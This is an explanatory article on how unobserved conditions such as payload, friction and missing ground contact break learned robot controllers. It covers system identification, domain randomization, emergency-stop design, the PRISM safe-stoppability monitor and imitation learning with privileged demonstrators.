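# Distribution Shift and Hidden Context Variables in Learned Robot Controllers

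## Conditions a robot cannot observe, and how they break a learned controller

A learned robot controller is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands using a rule learned in training rather than equations written by an engineer. The program can learn this rule, usually called a policy, by trial and error in a simulator, with a numerical reward for good behaviour (reinforcement learning), or by imitating recorded demonstrations. Engineers run such controllers on walking robots, drones and robot arms.

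Training always covers a limited set of conditions, such as certain loads, floors, winds and levels of motor wear. That set is the policy's training range, and anything beyond it is out-of-distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions or inputs in training and those in use. Some shifts are easy to notice, such as a loss of light, which a camera detects. Others can't be measured directly by any of the robot's sensors. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a legged robot that learned to walk on a tiled floor and now has to cross asphalt or carry cargo. An ordinary robot has no sensor for the friction of the floor or the weight on its back, but these may still cause it to slip or lift its legs with too little force.

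A robot's state is the information about a given moment needed to predict what happens next, given the next command. It includes joint angles, joint speeds, and the tilt and velocity of the body. An observation is what the sensors report of that state, usually with noise and gaps. For most robots, much of the observation is proprioception, the sensing of the robot's own body. A hidden context variable is a condition that affects how the robot moves or what it should do, that changes slowly or rarely, and that no sensor measures. Typical examples are payload, friction and wind. Beukman and colleagues distinguish context from state by timescale: joint angles change after every action, while the friction of a floor stays the same for a long time. Because a context variable changes slowly, a robot has many steps of motion to gather evidence about it before it changes again.

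### Hidden parameters in a decision process

The standard mathematical model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the policy picks an action a, and the next state s′ comes from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a). A reward scores the step, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The model assumes that s and a are enough to predict s′. With an unknown weight on board they are not, and the repair is to add one more symbol:

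s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, z)

Here z stands for the hidden context variables, which the policy never receives as input. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced this form, writing θ for z. Its examples were a bat of unknown weight, a cup with an unknown amount of liquid and a car with unfamiliar handling. In that version, z is drawn at random at the start of each task and stays constant until the task ends. The agent knows when a new task has begun, but not the new value of z.

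*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduces a closely related model of that name, motivated by websites where a visitor's age or device is unknown. Each context selects a complete decision process with its own transitions and, in general, its own rewards, while the states and actions are the same in every context. Hallak and colleagues argue against making z part of the state because a fixed context never turns into another one, so the enlarged model would split into disconnected parts and generalize worse. They also note that an episode may be too short to identify the context, a limit that matters for robots. A reasonable aim is then to do as well as possible in the worst context.

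Both models are special cases of the partially observable Markov decision process, in which hidden quantities may change at every step. Both restrict when these quantities can change, which makes inference much easier, but the restriction does not always hold for real machines. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes contexts that stay constant for an episode, contexts that evolve by themselves, and contexts that depend on the agent's own states and actions. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives the examples of friction, which changes abruptly when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass, and the battery, which drains gradually as a result of what the robot does. The assumption that the agent knows when z has changed is probably the most fragile, because a robot gets no signal when, for example, a screw comes loose.

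### Changed effects and changed inputs

A payload and a dirty lens can both make a policy fail, but they affect different parts of the robot's interaction with its environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of that interaction into five mechanisms that can change independently: the starting state, the mapping from state to observation, the execution of the policy on its hardware, the transition to the next state, and the reward. A dirty lens changes the mapping from state to observation, p(o | s), so the same state s produces a different observation o. A payload changes the transition, p(s′ | s, a), so taking the same action a from the same state leads to a different next state s′.

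Unfamiliar inputs can result from a change in physics as well as from a changed sensor. Suppose a robot acquires a load between one step and the next. At that instant, its observation is the same as it would have been without the load, so the policy sends the usual command, but the outcome differs. The next observation reflects that outcome, the policy responds to it, and the result is off again. After dozens of steps, the robot may be in postures that never came up in training, where nothing constrains a neural network's output to be sensible. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs will therefore detect the load late.

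The distinction also limits what a test can prove. A policy's success under new lighting is not evidence that it will cope with new loads. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods varied with the mechanism that changed, and that no method was best for every mechanism.

### A lifting axis with half a kilogram too much

One small machine is enough to show most of this in numbers. A motor moves a carriage up and down a vertical rail. Newton's law for it is

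m·a = F − m·g

where m is the total mass, F the upward force of the motor, g = 9.8 m/s², and a is now acceleration, not action. The controller suits a carriage of 1 kg. It sends 9.8 newtons to cancel the weight, adds a spring-like correction of 50 newtons per metre of error, and damps the motion:

F = 9.8 + 50·(h − x) − d·v

with h the desired height, x the measured height, v the velocity and d a damping constant. A 1 kg carriage comes to rest exactly at h.

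Now someone bolts a 0.5 kg part to the carriage, and no sensor detects it. The carriage starts at rest at h, so the controller sends 9.8 N as before. The acceleration is now (9.8 − 14.7)/1.5, or about −3.3 m/s², instead of zero. A hundredth of a second later, the carriage is moving down at about 3 cm/s. The same state and action now lead to a different next state because of a condition the robot cannot observe, here the added mass, which is represented by z in P(s′ | s, a, z). The carriage sinks until the spring term supports the additional 4.9 N of weight, at an error of 4.9/50 = 0.098 m, so it settles 9.8 cm too low.

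If the training runs all stayed within, say, 2 cm of h, the controller now operates permanently at positions outside its training data. The formula above still gives a reasonable force there because it is linear. A neural network fitted to data from the 2 cm band might not, and its error could be smaller than 9.8 cm or much larger.

A faulty height sensor can leave the carriage resting at the same height as the payload does. If the sensor reads 9.8 cm too high, the carriage again rests 9.8 cm low, but the measured error is zero and the motor force is 9.8 N. With the payload, the measured error is 9.8 cm and the force is 14.7 N. The relation between command and motion therefore distinguishes the two faults.

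The example resembles real learned controllers. *End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a widely used arrangement in which the policy outputs desired joint positions and a proportional-derivative law (a spring term plus a damping term) converts them into torque. A policy trained this way on the lifting axis, without the separate 9.8 N, would learn to aim 19.6 cm above the desired height, since 50 N/m times 0.196 m is 9.8 N. The weight of the nominal robot (the robot in the condition assumed in training) is then encoded somewhere in the network, so an engineer cannot simply look it up and correct it. *APEX* (2026) addresses the resulting tracking error in robot arms and notes that users of commercial arms often cannot access the low-level law either.

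Classical control has remedies for a steady offset like this. A stiffer spring reduces it, so at 100 N/m the carriage would sit 4.9 cm low. But large gains amplify measurement noise and can cause oscillation, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. They also describe the integral term, which accumulates past error and drives the steady error to zero. On the lifting axis, it would grow until it supplied 4.9 N, the weight of the unseen part. This works because the payload adds one constant force along one line. On a walking robot, a load also changes the inertia and the balance, and the correction may grow too slowly to prevent a fall.

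### Tolerating the change

Suppose the payload can be anything from 0 to 1 kg, and the controller must be the same for every payload. Cancelling the weight at the middle of the range, 14.7 N, minimizes the largest error.

| Payload | Force needed at rest | Controller set for no payload | Controller set for mid-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 N | No error | 9.8 cm high |
| 0.5 kg | 14.7 N | 9.8 cm low | No error |
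| 1 kg | 19.6 N | 19.6 cm low | 9.8 cm low |

The compromise halves the largest error, but the controller is no longer accurate for the empty carriage, perhaps the most common case. No function of height and velocity can avoid this tradeoff at the same stiffness. At rest at height h, the carriage needs 9.8 N when empty and 19.6 N when full, but a policy that receives only height and velocity has to send the same force in both cases.

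Domain randomization applies this response on a large scale. Engineers train the policy in a simulator whose physical parameters vary at random between episodes, so that one policy learns to work across them. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), this method has been used to transfer a vision-based policy from simulation to a 24-joint robot hand that turns objects in its fingers, and a version that widens the parameter ranges as the policy improves extended this to a physical Rubik's Cube. The survey also describes a four-legged robot for which randomizing the dynamics was not enough. Its policy transferred only after engineers had improved the model of the motors and randomized what remained uncertain.

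How much performance a single policy loses depends on how much the contexts differ. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a goal whose location depends on a hidden context. If the possible goal areas overlap, the agent can head straight for the overlap and do nearly as well as one that knows the context. If they lie in different directions, it has to visit them one after another, and its average result can become arbitrarily bad. *Phys2Real* (2025) observes that randomized policies often learn averaged behaviour, giving up performance for robustness. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, point out that too wide a randomization range makes the policy conservative, while too narrow a range makes it fail on the real robot.

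### Inferring it and adapting

On the lifting axis, a better option is to calculate the mass from the controller's output. A carriage at rest has zero acceleration, so F = m·g. The controller is sending 14.7 N, so the mass is 14.7/9.8 = 1.5 kg. Replacing the 9.8 in the control law with 14.7 makes the carriage rise to the right height.

System identification is the general form of this calculation: estimating physical parameters from the relation between commands and the motion that follows. Sobanbabu and colleagues write it as a search for the parameters θ that minimize

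Σ ‖x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t); θ)‖²

where x(t) is the recorded state, u(t) the command, and f a simulator's prediction of the next state. The best θ is the one under which the simulator would have predicted what the robot really did.

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) used a simulated pendulum to compare measuring hidden parameters with training a policy to tolerate a range of them. The pendulum's nominal mass and length were 1 kg and 1 m, but the hidden true values were 2 kg and 1.5 m. Each policy's score was its accumulated penalty, written as a negative number, so values nearer zero are better. A policy trained at the nominal values scored −771. One trained over the whole plausible range, which included the true system, scored −749, a difference within the noise. A policy trained at parameters estimated from ten short runs with random torques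 scored −344, and using fifty runs raised the score to −337.

The gap is large, but the comparison favored measurement because only the mass and length were unknown and the simulator could match the true pendulum exactly. Real robots also have backlash, delays and contacts that no choice of mass and length will reproduce, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful there.

Their procedure estimates first and trains afterwards, but a robot that picks up a load in the middle of a job needs the estimate while it works. Many designs therefore feed recent motion and commands into a small network that outputs a short vector, which the policy takes as an additional input. This vector, called a latent context estimate, stands in for z, but its entries need not correspond to physical quantities such as mass or friction coefficients. The best-known design of this type is Rapid Motor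 Adaptation, a method for four-legged robots. In simulations for *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), an estimator of explicit parameters detected a change in payload or joint limits within 0.4 seconds.

Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* that such an estimate moderately improved a real robot arm's success at pushing a box to a target. When the box's mass and the surface's friction varied, a domain-randomized policy succeeded in 69 per cent of trials without an estimate and 78 per cent with a latent estimate from a network trained to predict the next state. When the centre of mass varied as well, the figures were 32 and 48 per cent. In that harder test, a policy with an estimator trained to output the true physical parameters succeeded in 33 per cent of trials, no better than the policy without an estimate.

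### Detecting it and stopping

The remaining response does not require an estimate of the mass. The nominal model predicts that the carriage will stay at h, so if the carriage sinks far enough below h, the discrepancy triggers an alarm. With a threshold of 5 cm, any payload above about 0.26 kg triggers it. A lower threshold would detect lighter payloads but would also cause more alarms from harmless bumps.

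Such an alarm does not depend on a correct diagnosis. This helps because Wibowo and colleagues regard identifying an unknown source of shift from observed data as an open problem. A stiff bearing or a weakening motor would also trigger the alarm. The alarm does not determine how the robot should respond. Cutting power to a lifting axis drops the load unless a brake holds it, and a drone or a walking robot has no brake to apply.

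### What motion alone cannot settle

The inference from 14.7 N to 1.5 kg assumed that only the mass could have changed. A 1 kg carriage would also rest 9.8 cm low if a snagged cable pulled it down with a constant 4.9 N, or if a worn motor delivered only two thirds of the force the controller commands. All three cases look identical while the carriage is at rest.

A small push distinguishes the cable from the heavier carriage. When the commanded force is 2 N above the holding force, the 1.5 kg carriage accelerates at 1.33 m/s², while the 1 kg carriage with the cable accelerates at 2 m/s². The worn motor's equation is 1·a = (2/3)·F − 9.8. Multiplying both sides by 1.5 gives 1.5·a = F − 14.7, which is the equation of the heavier carriage, so no command can distinguish those two by their motion. This doesn't matter for holding a height, because the same correction works for both, but deciding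 whether to replace the motor would require another sensor, such as a scale under the load.

The same ambiguity occurs in real identification problems. In *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties*, Song and Boularias (2020) had a robot push unknown objects slowly across a table. Slow pushing reveals only the product of mass and friction, so 1 kg with a friction value of 98 newtons per kilogram fits the data as well as 2 kg with 49 or 20 kg with 4.9. Any of these pairs predicts the motion on the table, but predicting whether the object will tip over at the edge requires the mass itself. Song and Boularias therefore kept a set of candidate models, each with a probability, and one of their strategies was to choose the push for which the candidates' predictions differed most. *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification*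 (2017) shows that in jointed robots, some masses could belong to either of two connected links without affecting the motion. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) deals with joints that lack torque sensors, where only the combined effect of friction and limb inertia can be observed, and adds energy measurements to separate the two.

Other variables are identifiable, but only once the robot acts. A carriage parked on the lower end of its rail gives the same readings with a payload as without one. Wibowo and colleagues construct an example with a camera. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and the camera shows "left" with probability 0.7. Then the probability of starting on the left drops to 0.3 and, at the same time, the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" with probability 0.7, so the agent cannot detect the change by looking, but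 it can by taking a step sideways. Similarly, a humanoid switched on while hanging from a crane may be unable to detect whether the floor carries its weight until it moves.

A drawback of acting to identify a hidden condition is that the exploratory commands come from a policy that does not yet have the right estimate. In pendulum tests, Iannotta and colleagues mostly got slightly better results when the estimator used 10 past steps instead of 30. They attribute this to the start of each run, when a longer window makes the policy act on incomplete information for more steps.

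## A humanoid switched on while hanging from a crane

On 19 July 2025, Cix Liv of the robot combat company REK posted a video of a humanoid robot hanging from a crane. The robot flails its arms and legs until the crane comes down, narrowly missing the people beside it. Futurism quotes a follow-up post in which Liv explains that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A full-body policy commands the legs, trunk and arms together. Liv also wrote that the robot could still walk afterwards.

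This explanation depends on Liv's account. Futurism could not tell whether the clip was a publicity stunt, and Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, noted that nobody had independently verified it. eWeek's *Robot Fight Club Powered By VR Will 'Be The Next UFC'* (2025) gives a different cause, saying the robot "lost his stability sensors". But a later Futurism article (2025), drawing on Liv's interview with the journalist Ashlee Vance, again gives the missing ground contact as the cause.

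Reports disagree about the place and the robot too. Fox News puts the scene in a factory in China, but San Francisco is much more likely. The voices on the video appear to belong to REK's own staff, and *Inside San Francisco's Robot Fight Club* (Vance, 2025) reported that August that REK had worked out of a warehouse in the city for the past few months. The Chinese factory probably comes from another video, from May 2025, in which a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashes on a test frame. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, the two engineers dodged the blows and switched the robot off, and nobody was hurt. The cause is unknown. New Atlas guessed that a tether at the head might register as a loss of balance, which would make the two cases alike.

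Futurism thinks REK's robot is a Unitree G1, but Ngo and the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) call it the larger H1. Fox News calls it an H1 in its text and a G1 in a caption. We don't need to settle which it is, because engineers run the same kinds of policy on both.

### Balance corrections without a floor

*HAFO* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for Unitree humanoids with fairly typical inputs: the joint angles and speeds, the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the controller's own previous command, and instructions such as the desired walking speed. None of these measures force under the feet, so ground contact is a hidden context variable. The paper presents its controller as the first for locomotion that can start and run safely while the robot hangs from a rope.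 If so, training ordinarily leaves out the case where the feet carry no weight.

Liv did not explain how a missing floor leads to thrashing. The following account is reconstructed from mechanics and the usual design of these controllers, and its numbers are invented.

The legs move as soon as the policy starts. As on the lifting axis, the policy outputs desired joint positions, and a spring-like law turns the position error into torque. Suppose standing takes 30 newton-metres at each knee, and the spring term supplies 150 newton-metres per radian. To hold a slightly bent knee under the robot's weight, the policy has to aim for an angle 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) straighter than the knee's actual angle. When the robot hangs from the crane, its legs don't carry that weight and almost nothing opposes the motors, so both knees kick out by about 11 degrees and set the body swinging in its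 harness.

The policy then receives a tilt reading and tries to correct it. On the floor, a robot that tips forward can recover with a step: one leg swings forward while the other, planted on the ground, absorbs the reaction. In the air, with no planted leg, the hip motor that swings the leg forward also turns the trunk forward. This increases the tilt, and the policy responds to the next observation with a larger step. For example, if each step on the floor halves the tilt, a tilt of 8 degrees falls to 1 degree after three steps. If each step in the air increases it by a quarter, the same tilt passes 24 degrees after five.

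Meanwhile the harness pulls the trunk back like a pendulum, so the corrections alternate in direction. Some of them will push the robot the way it is already swinging and make it swing higher. Before long the robot is in postures outside its training data. The motion stops growing only when it reaches the limits of the motors, the joints or, in this case, the crane.

A policy that reacts weakly to tilt might just make stepping motions in the air rather than thrashing. If this reconstruction is right, the robot's logs should show a change in measured tilt before each burst of leg motion. If the cause was instead a wrong motor setting, for example, the thrashing might begin without such a change.

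A policy could in principle detect the missing floor. In the example, a standing robot's knees stay 11 degrees short of their commanded angle, while a hanging robot's knees reach it. The inputs listed by Dong and colleagues include both the joint angles and the previous command, so they contain the evidence. But a network learns to use it only if training includes both situations. Dong and colleagues therefore simulate a rope as a spring and damper that pull the robot's pelvis towards a chosen position x_des with the force

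K_p·(x_des − x) + K_d·(v_des − v)

where x and v are the pelvis's actual position and velocity, v_des is the desired velocity, and K_p and K_d set the stiffness and damping. Raising x_des takes weight off the feet. Training increases these forces gradually and varies where and when they act. In simulation, the resulting controller hung steadily and then went over to moving on the ground, without a separate rule for switching between the two.

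### Checking before switching on

A simpler safeguard is to check that the robot is standing before the policy starts. The *FALCON Deployment Guide*, written for a controller that runs on Unitree and Booster humanoids, includes this step in its testing protocol, along with trying everything in simulation and beginning with low motor gains. An example program on FFTAI, the support site of the robot maker Fourier, pauses until the operator presses a key to confirm that the robot is standing firmly on the ground.

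Both depend on a person reading the instruction and checking the robot's feet. Software could check instead. If the knee torques are near zero while the robot holds a fixed pose, something else is carrying its weight, and the program could refuse to start. This would probably have prevented the REK incident, if Liv's account is right.

Any such check covers only conditions that someone has thought of. A robot will pass a test for ground contact even if it stands on ice, carries a heavy pack or has a loose screw in its hip. The test also runs only at the start, and people may lift a running robot off the floor later. Training with a simulated rope, as Dong and colleagues did, also depends on someone thinking of the condition first. An alarm on joint speed or tilt doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause, but it helps only if the robot can then stop safely.

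### Stopping a robot that needs power to stand

The engineers in the May video could switch the robot off because the frame was holding it up. A robot standing on its own feet would fall if they switched it off.

Machinery standards mostly assume that a machine without power is harmless. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it and leaves the power on. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), an emergency stop must generally be category 0 or 1, unless keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the machine monitors its own standstill. But the safe state for a walking humanoid is a balanced stance, which requires power and a working control policy. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*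 (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting certification problem the "fail-passive gap".

Freezing the joints doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. It can slow quickly with both feet down, but if one foot is in the air, it first has to put that foot somewhere that will catch its weight. The time needed to stop therefore depends on when in the stride someone presses the button.

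Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured this on a G1 in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and sensing and radio delays raised the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. The standard formula for placing such a curtain assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the person would cover almost 1.8 metres in that time. In a separate test, they cut the robot's communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials.

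Twelve successes are encouraging but provide little evidence about rare failures. Ding and colleagues use for comparison a conventional emergency stop whose power switches have an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours, but they have no corresponding figure for the robot's balancing policy.

A controlled stop might also have been the wrong choice for REK's robot, because it hands control to another balancing policy, which could react to the missing floor just as the original one did. Cutting the power was the better option while the robot hung in the harness. The right way to stop thus depends on whether the robot is standing on the floor, the same hidden condition that seems to have caused the trouble.

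### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A controlled stop can fail, so PRISM, a monitor from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, uses the robot's current state to estimate beforehand whether one would work. Other learned alarms instead predict whether the task will fail.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, use a fixed fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. In the paper the arms are raised alongside the body, while in *Knowing Their Limits*, a news article on the project from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, they hang at the sides. Sun and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that the robot, starting from state x under this controller, reaches the stance within a time limit without falling, making a forbidden collision or forcing a joint past its limit.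 A state is stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, so a better fallback controller would make more states stoppable.

Sun and colleagues estimate V(x) with a neural network, because nobody can calculate it exactly for a robot with 29 joints and measuring it on hardware would break many robots. To get training data, they recorded a G1 as it picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They then loaded states from these recordings into a simulator, ran the fallback controller from each one and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to the outcome.

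Most states in such a recording are easy to classify, so simulating a stop from each one wastes effort. PRISM begins with three recordings and a rough monitor, and checks where that monitor makes its largest errors on a separate set of labelled states. It then samples states from the next three recordings, densely where errors are likely and sparsely elsewhere, retrains the monitor, and repeats the process. Sun and colleagues compared the resulting monitor with monitors trained on evenly spaced states.

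| Test | Training states | Unsafe states recognized | Safe states recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM, 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation | Even spacing, 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation | Even spacing, 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot | PRISM, 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot | Even spacing, 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real robot | Even spacing, 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

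In simulation, PRISM nearly matched the largest evenly sampled set with about 40 per cent fewer labelled states. The benefit is less clear in the real-robot test, which used five new recordings. PRISM recognized more of the unsafe states than either alternative, but it also flagged 30 per cent of the safe states as unsafe. The average of the shares of unsafe and safe states correctly identified is 82 per cent for PRISM and 85 per cent for either alternative, so an evenly trained monitor with a stricter threshold might have done just as well.

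The unsafe states were also more common than the emphasis on rare failures suggests, making up more than a quarter of the evenly sampled states in simulation. In most of them, the robot did not fall but stood still while its upper body hit something on the way to the final posture, typically during picking up or putting down. Such collisions are not surprising, because the fallback controller has no information about surrounding objects. It remains unclear how well the method finds failures that really are rare.

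Hidden conditions also affect the monitor. When Sun and colleagues raised the floor friction in simulation, the share of unsafe states it detected fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent. Changes in joint damping or motor gains made almost no difference. They attribute the drop to the robot's feet, which normally slip a little as it brakes. On a floor with more grip, the feet hold and the robot's momentum tips it over their edges. The robot can therefore stop safely from a given posture and speed on one floor but not on another.

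At the strictest threshold tested, the monitor recognized 99.4 per cent of unsafe states in simulation and wrongly flagged 38 per cent of safe ones. This result does not show that the monitor meets SIL 2, an industrial grade of safety reliability, although Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99 per cent satisfies its risk-reduction requirements. The machinery standards that Ding and colleagues apply use the hourly rate of dangerous failures for the complete safety function, including its hardware, which can't be obtained from a percentage of simulated states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on PRISM, describe its output as a probabilistic confidence and not a certifiable guarantee.

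PRISM alerts a human operator, and Sun and colleagues leave connecting it to automatic switching for future work. At the false-alarm rate measured on the real robot, a monitor that triggered the stop automatically would interrupt a lot of normal work.

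## Learning from a demonstrator who knows what the robot cannot observe

The sensor readings from REK's robot probably contained evidence of the missing floor, but a policy has to learn to use such evidence. A policy trained on demonstrations may not learn to do so, even when the hidden conditions vary in training, because the demonstrator often already knows them.

In imitation learning, engineers record what a demonstrator does in each situation and train a network to predict the action. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as a fixed set of examples. The demonstrator may be a person operating the robot by remote control, or a program that reads the true payload and friction from a simulator. Either may have privileged information, which means facts the deployed robot will not have. For example, a person who has just packed a crate knows how heavy it is, but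 the robot cannot see the weight through its camera.

### Two boxes that look the same

Suppose a robot arm handles boxes that look identical. Half are light and need a grip force of 5 newtons, and half are heavy and need 20. A heavy box slips at 5 N, and 20 N crushes a light one. The fingers have a slip sensor, and the robot chooses its grip force again at each of ten steps. The demonstrator knows the weight of every box and uses the right force from the start.

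In the recordings, the demonstrator never grips too weakly, so the slip sensor never registers anything. The previous grip predicts the next one perfectly, so a network that copies it fits every step after the first without error.

When the network controls the robot, the previous grip in its input is one it chose itself. The recordings are evenly split on the first step, so suppose the network starts with the gentler 5 N. If the box is light, this grip is right for all ten steps. If the box is heavy, it slips, and the network repeats 5 N nine more times. The grip is therefore wrong at every step in half of all episodes. More recordings would not help, since they would all have the same pattern.

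Now let the network attempt the task while the demonstrator names the right grip at each step.

| Last grip | Slip | Next grip in the recordings | Demonstrator's answer during the robot's own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | No | 5 N | 5 N |
| 5 N | Yes | Never occurs | 20 N |
| 20 N | No | 20 N | 20 N |

After retraining on these answers, the network is wrong only on the first step, and only with heavy boxes. Each episode has ten steps and half of the episodes have heavy boxes, so it is wrong on 5 per cent of steps. In episodes of 100 steps, it would be wrong on 0.5 per cent, while the copying network would still be wrong half the time.

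This depends on starting with the weak grip. Neither box slips at 20 N, so a robot that started with that force would have to loosen its grip to find out which box it held.

### Compounding errors and DAgger

Cloned policies have a related weakness even when nothing is hidden. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator encounters. An error can lead to a situation missing from the recordings, where more errors are likely, so the total over T steps can grow as T²ε rather than Tε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that means up to 10 errors instead of 0.1.

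Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the general form of the correction procedure for the boxes. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then run it, and the demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation the policy reaches. They add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat. This training is called on-policy because it uses situations produced by the learner's own actions, while behavioural cloning is off-policy.

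DAgger's upper bound on extra cost is roughly u·T·ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner produces, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. When the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. An irreversible mistake can make u as large as T, which removes the advantage over cloning.

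Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game whose track floats in space. A cloned policy did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with one lap of about 1,000 labelled images, the policy never fell off the track.

A person can take their time labeling a game image, but judging the right force for a moving robot arm is harder. In simulation, the demonstrator can be a program, which makes labels easy to produce. Rapid Motor Adaptation uses such labels to train its estimator on the robot's own motion, and one quadrotor controller learns from 1,000 simulated teachers.

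### When a learner takes its own guess as evidence

DAgger corrects the copying network, but why a more capable learner would copy itself is less obvious. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) uses an example with two boxes to explain this. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model fitted to recordings of the demonstrator correctly infers that if the demonstrator opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

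Then the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as if the demonstrator had made it, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the true probability is still one half. The model should instead treat its own actions as interventions, a term from causal inference for values set from outside. An intervention provides evidence about its effects but not about its usual causes, so the model should learn from the contents of the box and not from its choice to open it.

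Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, apply this to the contextual decision processes of Hallak and colleagues. A context z is fixed for each episode. The demonstrator's policy π_E(a | s, z) depends on it, while the learner has only the history of states and actions. An off-policy learner's belief about the context is then proportional to

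p(z) · ∏ π_E(a_i | s_i, z) · P(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, z)

where the product runs over all past steps. The on-policy belief is the same without the factor π_E. That factor is correct for actions the demonstrator took and wrong for the learner's own.

The first experiment uses a slot machine with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. Each pull produces a success or failure signal, which is sometimes false. The demonstrator knows the correct lever but occasionally pulls another one.

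Suppose the signal is false 10 per cent of the time and the demonstrator pulls a wrong lever 10 per cent of the time. The learner pulls a lever and gets a failure signal. This signal is nine times more likely if a particular other lever is correct than if the pulled one is, so the odds of the pulled lever against that other lever should fall by a factor of nine. The on-policy learner makes only this update. The off-policy learner also treats its own pull as evidence, as if the demonstrator had made it. A demonstrator would pull this lever with probability 0.9 if it were correct but only 0.025 if the other one were, which multiplies the odds by 36. Each failure therefore raises the odds in favour of a wrong lever by a factor of 36/9 = 4, and the learner keeps pulling it.

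If the signal were false only 1 per cent of the time, a failure would divide the odds by 99, and the learner would try another option. With a demonstrator this reliable, the learner stops switching once the signal is false more than about 3 per cent of the time. Swamy and colleagues varied the two error rates and found that a small change could turn an off-policy learner that matched the demonstrator into one that repeated its first choice indefinitely, which they call latching. After 2,000 pulls, a latched learner was still right only one time in five, the rate of random guessing. The on-policy learner matched the demonstrator wherever the signal carried any information.

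Both learners applied Bayes' rule with known probabilities instead of using trained networks, so the latching did not come from too little data or too small a model.

A less reliable demonstrator helps the off-policy learner. If the demonstrator pulls a wrong lever half the time, the ratio of 36 drops to 4, and a failure again counts as evidence against the lever. Engineers can use this effect by adding noise to the demonstrator's actions so that the recordings include recoveries, as in the DART method described in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026). In the box example, if the demonstrator occasionally gripped a heavy box too weakly, the recordings would include a slip and its correction, and cloning might then be enough.

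### How far history can make up for missing knowledge

Swamy and colleagues call a problem asymptotically realizable if a growing history eventually lets the learner act as the demonstrator would, even though it cannot do so at first. The boxes are an example. The main theorem concerns the gap between the demonstrator's and the learner's average reward per step in very long episodes:

on-policy: gap ≤ H · ε_on(∞)

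off-policy: gap ≤ Σ [ε_off(t) + δ(t)]

Here ε_on(t) is the learner's mismatch with the demonstrator at step t in situations that result from the learner's own actions, and ε_off(t) is the mismatch in the demonstrator's situations. H limits how much performance the demonstrator loses in recovering from any one mistake, and δ(t) measures how uncertain the context remains given the history. The on-policy bound depends only on the error that remains in the long run, while the off-policy bound adds up every error since the start.

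The paper uses a walk along a cliff to show that the second bound can't be improved in general. Suppose the policy steps off with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The error at each step approaches zero, but the chance of still being on the path after 99 steps is 1/2 · 2/3 · … · 99/100, or 1 per cent. An on-policy learner could not climb back up either, which is why H appears in its bound. The theorem is therefore encouraging when the robot can grip a box again after it slips, but not when the box breaks.

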